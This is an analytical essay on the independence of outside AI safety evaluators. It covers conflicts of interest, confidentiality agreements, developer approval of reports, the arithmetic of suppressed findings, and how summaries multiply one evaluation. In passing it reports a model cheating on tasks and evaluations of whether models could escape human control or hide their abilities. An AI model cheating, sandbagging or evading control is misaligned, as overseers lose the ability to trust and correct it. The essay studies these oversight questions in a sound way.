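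### Colleagues, spouses and job offers

Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) names particular people, and its most troubling example comes from METR's disclosures. One of the evaluators who assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, shortly before the company's planned public share sale, was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to a standard question about whether any evaluator was also working for the developer. The answer was correct, but as Bak-Coleman says, the question was too narrow, because someone hoping for a job has at least as much reason to please the company as someone who already has one. According to Bot Mutiny, the METR team amounted to only about two and a half full-time people, so one member could have had considerable influence.

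The assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. That would alarm a safety-minded reader but might appeal to an investor, so it isn't obvious which answer would have helped a job applicant. There was still a conflict of interest, and it is public only because METR disclosed it.

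Other people have moved from developers to evaluators. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* the following spring, which covered OpenAI and three other developers. Bak-Coleman objects that the report's conflict checklist did not mention Cunningham's former job, and notes that the journal PNAS treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people, and is a named contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on AI and mental health that tested the same model. Axios reporter Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had also recently joined METR.

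Former employees may keep friends, shares or loyalty, but some leave because they have lost faith in the company, so a job on someone's CV doesn't show what they think of their former employer. Wired reported in December 2025 that Cunningham told colleagues when he left OpenAI that its economics team was under growing pressure to advocate for the company. Page Hedley, another of Bak-Coleman's examples, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and now runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. In 2025 he helped to organise an open letter urging two state attorneys general to block OpenAI's planned restructuring.

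Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, might even be biased against the developer it assesses. Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. If Anthropic still holds its stake, it could benefit from a harsh verdict on OpenAI by a company it partly owns. Readers would then have reason to discount Goodfire's criticism of OpenAI somewhat and to take its praise more seriously. But Goodfire may also hope for more work from OpenAI, which could bias it the other way. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

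In a statement that Gyges quotes, METR said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre in Berkeley that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges also points to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving and whom METR thanked in some of its early work. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and that METR's staff would have trouble meeting that standard.

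Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation ended. This answers the charge that the investigator was judging a spouse's organisation at the time. There could still have been a conflict of interest if the couple already knew that the appointment was likely, and the timing doesn't show whether they did.

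### Disclosure, recusal and the shortage of experts

Evaluators have policies on conflicts of interest. METR commits to reducing them where it can and disclosing the rest in each report. Under its policy, staff imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. OpenAI's arrangements with its four assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

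AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a leading lab are well placed to evaluate its models. This argument has some merit, because an evaluator who has trained a large model knows which questions to ask about training, while someone without that experience might accept an evasive answer. According to Gyges, METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, so it probably cannot easily replace a specialist who steps aside. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considered OpenAI's four partners credible, though he complained that the access fell short of what the company's chief executive had promised.

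Scarce expertise is a good reason to let people with ties take part, but it does not make their agreement stronger evidence. Some ties are also easy to avoid. Even if few people can judge Anthropic's research, someone negotiating for a job there could pause either the talks or the assessment. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test to the whole field and doubts that the public would think the field passes. His argument is partly about legitimacy, since an honest evaluator may still fail to reassure anyone who knows who its donors and friends are.

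Disclosure lets readers adjust for a conflict of interest, but it relies on them to adjust by the right amount. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates came out too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they could keep it secret, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A professional evaluator with a reputation to protect might behave better than a student paid for one afternoon. Recusal avoids the problem because readers do not have to estimate the bias of someone who took no part.

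### What happened in three other fields

Nobody has measured how payment or friendship affects AI evaluators, but researchers have studied how money affects people who judge bonds, drugs and pollution.

Until the early 1970s, investors paid for credit ratings. In 1970 Moody's began to charge bond issuers instead, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of nearly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's began to charge issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was confined to bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers.

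The study was not a randomised experiment, but its use of Moody's as a benchmark makes it unlikely that a change in the economy explains the result. It offers the closest parallel to an evaluator that, like Apollo Research, charges developers a market fee and hopes for repeat business. The agencies' ratings rose where the fees were high or the case was doubtful, and evaluating a new AI model near a danger threshold would involve both a valuable client and a doubtful case. A limit like FAR.AI's should weaken the effect, since the agencies came to depend on issuers for most of their ratings income. The study is of little relevance to METR, which charges no one.

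*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review to which Bak-Coleman links, provides the largest body of evidence for drugs. It combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). For example, if 60% of unsponsored studies had favourable results, about 76% of sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their results.

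Companies' preference for testing promising drugs may again explain part of the gap, but the reviewers also found that sponsored studies did no worse on standard quality checks and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The gap therefore probably comes from choices that those checks do not cover, such as which rival drug to compare with, at what dose, and which results to publish. An AI developer makes similar choices when it picks the checkpoint, the time allowed and the terms of publication, and an evaluator can run a flawless test within those limits. The comparison is imperfect because drug companies often design and run the trials themselves, so in that respect a sponsored trial is more like a developer's own system card than an outside evaluation.

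The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. State rules required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and each factory chose and paid its own. The researchers changed this system for about half of 473 factories over two years. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements as a check, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings.

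Audits under the old system gave almost no information about compliance. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, whereas repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Even if every violation they reported was real, they passed 52 of every 59 offenders. A report that a factory complied would then have had a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1, barely better than that of an evaluator that copies the developer. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. Many auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. Factories audited under the new system also cut their pollution.

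These figures almost certainly overstate the problem in AI. Gujarat's auditors competed on price in a market where an honest audit could cost more than the factory would pay, and their reports went to a regulator, not the public. METR and Apollo Research publish under their own names, and other researchers scrutinise their work. However, the Gujarat auditors had a reason to be accurate that AI evaluators lack, because an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again but nobody can check by repeat measurement whether a model's risk was "low".

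The trial is still relevant to unpaid evaluators such as METR. It stopped factories from both choosing and paying their auditors, whereas developers do choose METR. Because the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked at the same time, their results cannot show how much of the improvement METR gets from refusing fees alone.

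## Confidentiality agreements and what companies may remove

Developers normally require evaluators to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) before giving them access to an unreleased model. The agreement limits what the evaluator may reveal, and it may let the developer decide what the evaluator publishes. Even an impartial evaluator with its own data may therefore be unable to publish a conclusion, or may have to publish it without the evidence.

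### From a finding to a published report

After running its tests, the evaluator usually shows the developer a draft. According to Sato, METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, shortly before the model's release.

The developer then reviews the draft. It may check only for secrets, such as how it trained the model, or it may have the right to object to other material. It may also want time to fix a problem before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI included this delay among seven principles for its outside assessors. Researchers who find security holes in software often allow such a delay, because publishing a way around a safety filter before the company has closed it would help attackers. The delay is harder to justify when the evaluator finds that a model should not be in use at all.

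When a developer marks what it wants removed from an evaluator's report, it may leave the conclusion in place and take out only the evidence. Readers then cannot see how the evaluator tested the model, which makes the evaluator's agreement with the developer less convincing and its criticism easier for the developer to dismiss.

An evaluator's freedom to publish depends on whether the developer has a right of approval or only a right to notice. A developer with a right of approval can block a report by never approving it, while one with only a right to notice can comment but cannot stop the evaluator from publishing once the notice period ends. An evaluator that cannot publish may also be unable to tell anyone that it found something.

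### From secret pilots to approved reports

METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude were entirely under NDA. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to describe this work as an audit. METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect whether the companies released the models. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that the evaluators had not been able to retrain the model or test the final version.

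METR's agreements did not entitle it to speak out about a dangerous model, so its silence was about equally likely whether a model was dangerous or safe, and was not evidence of safety. Some people had nevertheless come to think of METR as an auditor, and anyone who expected it to raise the alarm would have taken its silence as reassurance.

METR's reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol went much further and included METR's methods and results. Each has a "note on independence" explaining that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. In a footnote to the Sol report, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and not judge the conclusions. METR made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. METR also considered it very reasonable for developers to check that a report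 does not accidentally reveal their secrets.

According to the same footnote, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish conclusions based only on information that had since become public, so it could presumably have published time horizons for the released model even if OpenAI objected. But its verdict on Sol relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so OpenAI may have been able to block it. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

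METR's statement that OpenAI changed no conclusions is good evidence about these three reports, but weaker evidence about how OpenAI would respond to a very damaging one. Such a statement can appear only in a report that the company has approved, so readers would not see one if OpenAI had blocked a report.

Because of OpenAI's review, the GPT-5 report left out details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report, according to Sato. The extracts could have helped a sceptical reader judge whether the model was hiding its abilities.

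METR's work with Anthropic developed differently, because METR was reviewing Anthropic's own risk reports. For a pilot review of a report on sabotage, METR (2025) received unredacted test data and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on, but could not publish the answers at the time. For the similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the full text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Readers still could not see the redacted passages, but METR could tell them whether the redactions were reasonable.

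This check covers only material that was originally in the report. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included a section on the automation of AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic had no specific redactions it wanted comment on. Yet the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. A company can therefore withhold a great deal of evidence without redacting anything from its report.

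### The process behind the Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated stronger rights for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, it wrote the public report.

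None of the four companies had the right to approve that report. METR sent them a draft one week before publication to notify them, and made only minor corrections and additions in response. METR called this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval. Because the report covered several companies, no single company could stop it by objecting.

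METR let each company withdraw silently at any time before approving the release of its information. A company could therefore have read its private report, disliked it and withdrawn without the public knowing that it had taken part. There is no sign that any company did this, but none would be expected under those terms. The four companies in the report chose to stay, but a company with worse results might have had more reason to leave.

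The companies could also remove or anonymise their information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this was subjective. According to the report's summary statement, no redacted information was important to those conclusions except where noted. METR reports that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, but these redactions did not meet its threshold for a note. Removing such details makes well-founded conclusions look less well supported than they are.

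METR also explained how its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgment. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful author would leave out such claims anyway, so the omissions bias the report only if METR was more willing to include equally weak claims that flattered the companies. METR did not say whether it had done so. It stood by its conclusions despite these compromises, but said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

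### The arithmetic of silence

A developer with the right to block reports can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose a developer engages five evaluators who do not rely on it or on one another. As before, each says "safe" with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is not. The developer suppresses any objections and announces only that an outside evaluator found the model safe.

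Suppose a developer engages five evaluators under confidentiality agreements that let it announce only favorable results, and each evaluator independently passes a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe model with probability 0.3. If the model is safe, the probability that at least one evaluator passes it is 1 − 0.1⁵, or almost exactly 1. If the model is unsafe, the probability is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. An announcement that an evaluator passed the model therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, whereas a single evaluator that was certain to publish would have provided a ratio of 3.

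| Evaluators engaged | Likelihood ratio of the announcement | Reader's confidence that the model is safe, starting from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1, certain to publish | 3.0 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 85% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 78% |
| 10 | 1.03 | 76% |

Readers can recover much of the lost information if they know whom the developer engaged. Suppose three of the five evaluators publish favourable reports and two publish nothing. A reader who has never heard of the other two will triple the odds three times and become almost 99% confident that the model is safe. A reader who knows about them, and knows that only objections go unpublished, should be 62% confident, down from 75% before any evaluator reported.

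A report may be missing for an innocent reason, such as the evaluator running out of time or having agreed only to give private advice. If readers know that a single evaluator stays silent only when it objects, its silence should lower their confidence from 75% to 30%, as a published objection would. If half of all favourable reports also go unpublished for ordinary reasons, their confidence should fall only to 66%. A developer whose evaluators often stay silent can therefore hide an objection more easily than one whose evaluators almost always publish.

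Unlike the developer in these examples, real developers have not suppressed every objection. Anthropic published Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI approved a report in which METR described how often Sol cheated. It is harder for readers to find out how many evaluations took place. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Without that reporting, outsiders might have been unable to tell whether the test never happened or its results were never published. The refusal is weaker evidence of danger than a suppressed result would be, because the institute had not yet found anything in that model to suppress.

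An evaluator's own confidentiality rules can make its silence harder to interpret. METR described six levels of confidentiality in February 2026. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know which developer made it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock conversations. METR considers even confirming that it lacks access to something a possible slip, because listeners could work out by elimination what it does have access to. These precautions help METR keep its promises, but they prevent the public from knowing when to expect a report.

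METR also tells its staff to base any comments about AI companies on public information alone. If a staff member praises a company's safety work in an interview, the praise should therefore not reflect what METR has seen inside the company, though listeners may assume it does.

### What each side needs to keep secret

Anthropic says it keeps some information confidential because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. For example, an evaluator that explained exactly how it got past a safeguard against biological weapons would be giving instructions to others. METR adds that developers can share specific technical details more readily if they know the evaluator will not pass them on. A rule that made everything public might therefore lead developers to share less with evaluators.

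Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list the material that developers may want to protect. A model's design and training methods would help competitors, and its training data may include users' personal information. But a company might also hide its training data to defend against copyright claims, or obscure which version of a model it submitted so it could sell a different one. Readers who see only the word "confidential" beside a redaction cannot tell whether the secret protects the public, the company's competitive position or its reputation.

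Evaluators also need to keep some information secret. If a developer's training data included an evaluator's questions, later models could score well by memorising the answers. The questions may also be dangerous, for instance if they test knowledge of cyberattacks. A developer that knows precisely what an evaluator measures could improve the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars used steering position, speed and other signals to detect official emissions tests and change how the engine's emission controls worked. AI developers usually know when a test is taking place without such a detector, because they run the computers.

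The conflict can be stated precisely. Let *P* be the information that one party wants to keep from the other, and *R* the information that it needs from the other. With *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator, there is a mutual privacy problem when both

*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

Each party needs information that the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need to know how the developer trained the model. The developer may need proof that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and not trying to copy the model, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the tests.

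Evaluators usually reach a model through the developer's servers, which can record every question. Some developers offer customers a setting that stops the servers from keeping data, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get this setting or could verify that it works. The creators of ARC-AGI, a collection of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private one.

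Keeping test methods from developers can also make evaluations less effective. After reading an early audit of one of its models by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their models, but they prefer giving evaluators more access and information to having the two sides plan tests together. They think this preserves more independence, even if evaluators waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

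A neutral intermediary that could see both sides' secrets might solve part of the problem, as might cryptographic methods that prove a developer is not recording the tests. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on such a proof. For now, developers have more bargaining power than evaluators because evaluation is mostly voluntary, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse the evaluation.

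### The dispute over publication in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with negotiations over the details, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

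The companies feared that evaluators working inside one developer might carry its secrets to another. According to one of the two people, the measures under discussion included barring them from working inside two developers at once and having company employees observe their work. Observation might prevent leaks, but it would also show the developer how the evaluator tests its models, which is the problem Bucknall and colleagues describe. The ban would prevent a team from comparing two companies directly.

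A separate person told Reuters that the information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, how a company scores its model's attempts at a task during training may be a trade secret, but it can also determine whether the model's reasoning is candid, as the accidental grading of private reasoning at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. A promise not to change an evaluator's conclusions does not settle such cases, since the company can still withhold evidence. In November, Anthropic withheld much of the most informative evidence behind METR's assessment of its research.

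Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI's agreements followed in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's assessors could publish after the company redacted confidential information.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one such agreement. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the report before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also list the access it requested and say which requests OpenAI refused.

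A second restriction could matter more. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. If it found that a released model deceived its users, it could report this and other researchers could check, but it would have to leave out the same finding about an internal model, which the public cannot test. Readers could therefore learn nothing about the internal models from a favourable public report, even though Transluce had examined at least one.

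The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. OpenAI's managers therefore cannot keep a bad result from everyone, although the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees the company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending the full report to an outside body that licenses evaluators, and to a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. The public would receive a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. The company could reply to the findings, but unresolved disputes would stay on the record.

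Apollo Research negotiated somewhat different terms. According to a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of the agreement. This right lets Apollo tell readers when a report is incomplete.

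A stricter rule applies to conversations with OpenAI's staff. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding as fact. But an attestation turns an employee's candid remark into a statement by the company, so readers should treat it as a developer assurance and not as Apollo's own finding. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers may never learn what the employee said.

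## How one finding comes to look like several

After an evaluator publishes a report, the developer summarises it, journalists write about it, and other organisations use it in their own assessments. Even if none of them tested the model, a reader may count each text as another source. Two of METR's findings about OpenAI models are examples. In August 2025 METR found that GPT-5 was unlikely to set off runaway AI research or escape human control, and in November it reached much the same conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

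METR's verdict on Codex-Max depended partly on its verdict on GPT-5. It had extended the GPT-5 verdict to later models if they improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3. In November, METR described Codex-Max as a low-risk improvement within that limit. It ran new tests and made a new forecast, but if it had misjudged what a model like GPT-5 could do, the mistake would probably have affected both verdicts. METR also acknowledged that its condition risked circularity, since a promise that future models will be safe if they are not much more capable leaves open how capable they will be. It planned to define later forecasts by time or computing power instead.

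### From METR's report to OpenAI's summary

METR reports that it received an early checkpoint of Codex-Max on 4 November and another on 7 November, which OpenAI later declared final. On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have affected the second checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a draft two days later. Some of its other evidence came from the early checkpoint, including three of the five attempts at each of the longest programming projects.

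OpenAI condensed this into a short passage of its system card. OpenAI named METR, said that the work lasted two weeks and stated that METR had worked on the "locked checkpoint". It kept METR's condition that the forecast held only if the trend did not break. But it left out the bug, the early checkpoint, the confidentiality agreement, its own right to approve METR's report and the fact that METR had not verified the assurances it received. OpenAI dated the system card 18 November, and METR's *Evaluation reports* page dates the full report 19 November, so some readers may have seen the summary first.

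OpenAI disclosed its usual terms elsewhere, on its page about external testing. It explained there that assessors sign confidentiality agreements, that it reviews and approves what they publish, and that it offers all of them compensation, which some decline. It gave METR's GPT-5 report as an example of work it had reviewed this way. The page also includes sample contract clauses, one of which makes the agreement's terms confidential, so an evaluator bound by it would need permission to tell readers what it had agreed to. The page presents outside assessments as a protection against "self-confirmation", but readers of the system card would have to find this page to learn how much control OpenAI had over publication.

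### News, scorecards and an international report

The newsletter TLDR AI's *OpenAI GPT-5, Cursor CLI, Grok ads* (2025) covered METR's GPT-5 report the day after the model's release and said METR had "determined" that GPT-5 lacked the abilities needed to pose a catastrophic risk "by a large margin". In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR reaches its conclusions "tentatively", calls the dangers "unlikely" and allows only "some margin". Both texts describe the same evaluation, but someone who read both might think that two groups had examined the model and one was more confident.

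Automated news sites can add still more versions of a report. PulseAugur, which publishes AI-written summaries, covered METR's evaluation of Codex-Max in *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max Evaluation Results* and again in a second entry that opens with the same sentence. Each entry is correctly labeled "1 source", but readers cannot tell from the label that both entries share that source. Both summaries include METR's warning about unforeseen breakthroughs but omit OpenAI's assurances and its right of approval.

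Scorecards differ in that they pass on the fact that outside testing took place. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices. Its *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers, including METR, with what each tested and the longest period of access. The list closely matches the testing that OpenAI described for GPT-5. It also includes Microsoft, whose approval should carry less weight than METR's because Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

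The Future of Life Institute gets much of its information from the companies it grades. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) includes a company survey with six questions about external testing before release. Fortune (2025) reported that the expert panel used public material and survey answers from five of the eight companies. In the Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI led the risk assessment category, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". This grade is evidence that OpenAI lets outsiders test its models, but it does not independently support what they found, because a company could earn the same credit if the outsiders had found serious faults.

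One reviewer for an earlier edition, which covered seven companies, told the Future of Life Institute that they had very low confidence that companies would detect dangerous capabilities in time. Minimal investment in outside evaluation lowered their confidence further.

In another scorecard, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this confusion by stating what they measured. They gave 12 companies' safety policies scores between 8% and 34%, based on whether the policies contained certain commitments, not how good those commitments were. They also noted that a company might not do what its policy promised.

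Governments receive the evidence in more condensed form. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing research with guidance from more than 100 experts. Its opening list of developments includes the claim that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR had estimated 80% time horizons of 26 minutes for GPT-5 and about 30 minutes for Codex-Max. The list gives no source for its figure, but it is probably METR's measurement, so a reader who knows METR's work should not treat it as confirmation by an international panel. However, the measurement relies less on OpenAI's statements than METR's verdict on risk does.

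Several of these documents also share authors. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the scorecard of safety policies, led a chapter of the international report. So did Ben Bucknall, who has written about the secrets that developers and evaluators keep from each other. The international report's writing group also included two lead writers on California's AI policy report and a member of Apollo Research, and its reviewers included OpenAI and Anthropic. The writers had full discretion over the content, but when these documents agree, the overlap in authors may be part of the reason.

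| Text | Whom it relies on | What it tells readers about the version and terms | New test of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on Codex-Max | METR's own tests, with assurances and benchmark scores from OpenAI | Dates of both checkpoints, the possible bug, confidentiality and OpenAI's approval | Yes |
| OpenAI's summary in the system card | METR | The "locked checkpoint", two weeks of work and some access to the model's reasoning | No |
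| OpenAI's page on external testing | METR's GPT-5 report, among others | General terms on confidentiality, approval and payment | No |
| TLDR AI | METR's GPT-5 report | That METR assessed the model before release | No |
| PulseAugur, two entries | METR's report on Codex-Max | Nothing beyond the model's name | No |
| Future of Life Institute's list of testers | Public material and companies' survey answers | What each tester covered and the longest period of access | No |
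| Bengio and colleagues' opening list | Probably METR, unnamed | Nothing | No |

### Whether the chain closes into a loop

These texts repeat one another, but their reporting is not fully circular. It would be only if METR used OpenAI's summary of METR's work as evidence, or if OpenAI cited a scorecard grade that rested on OpenAI's own account, and neither happened in these documents.

OpenAI's expectations came closest to returning to it as an outside finding. METR gave several reasons for thinking that Codex-Max was only a modest improvement, one of which was that OpenAI had expected this. OpenAI then reported that METR had found the model's capabilities "in line with expectations". METR's conclusion therefore rested partly on OpenAI's own view, but METR had also measured the model's time horizon, and that measurement could have contradicted OpenAI.

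Evaluators and developers also cite each other's work in ways that affect their reputations more than the evidence. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic in its account of reviewing Anthropic's report on sabotage. The quotation may improve a reader's opinion of both organisations, but it adds no evidence about the model.

### What evaluation reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how fully system cards describe outside evaluations, but it covers evaluation reports in general. It examined 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, including system cards and outside evaluators' own reports, and scored each from 0 to 2 on how fully it covered nine topics. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for "integrity", which covers how they were chosen and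 paid.

Only three of the 20 reports gave details of how evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details were mostly about people hired to provide human scores for comparison. None of the reports explained when its results would go out of date, for example after further training.

The outside evaluators did no better than the developers on integrity. All three METR reports scored 0, as did Apollo Research's report, the three involving the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's system card for o1. A developer that summarised those reports faithfully would have had little to say about the evaluators' terms. METR's later reports fill part of this gap with notes on independence. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests, and a three-point scale can't capture much detail.

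Staufer and colleagues also interviewed 10 experts. Some said that policymakers have little time for these reports and often read them only at a high level. Details left out of a summary may therefore never reach policymakers.

Better formats could help readers count tests instead of documents. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the widely used template for model cards, an earlier relative of system cards, has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a display that shows, for GPT-5, how many results on each topic came from the developer and how many from others. It also shows how far organisations' scores on the same benchmark differ. However, the label "third-party" does not show whether the developer had to approve the result.

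### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

Developers sometimes engage outsiders for reasons other than getting a second opinion. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, describes three purposes for outside assessment.

In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work. It may rerun the developer's tests, which produces new data but keeps any flaw in the method. It may instead review the design of the tests and find, for example, that a test meant to measure weapon-making ability really measures general knowledge of microbiology. Or it may review the whole argument from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe. Reviewing the design or the argument can add evidence, but it does not provide a second set of observations. The Forum acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch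 errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

In robustness assessments, outside evaluators choose their own methods or try to break through the model's safeguards. These assessments are the most likely to yield a second source, because the evaluators make their own observations and don't necessarily share the developer's blind spots. METR's time horizon measurement is one example, although METR's overall verdict also relied on OpenAI's assurances.

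In supplementation, outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff for its own assessment. OpenAI, for example, designed questions about biological weapons with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and then used them to test its models. Gryphon's knowledge probably improved the test, but the result was still OpenAI's, so the two organisations do not count as separate sources.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on virology questions that SecureBio had helped create, and SecureBio also ran its own virology test on the model. In SecureBio's test, GPT-5 scored 41.4% and human experts scored 22.6%. OpenAI gave a median expert score of 22.1%, so the two tests probably had many questions in common. Agreement between the two results would suggest that neither organisation had made a mistake in running the test, but not that the questions measure the ability to make a weapon.

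SecureBio's other tests used different methods, and their results were more mixed. On a task that involved automating laboratory work, a version of GPT-5 without safeguards scored 0.15, compared with 0.22 for people. A reader who saw only the virology scores would have thought the model was well ahead of human experts in every area.

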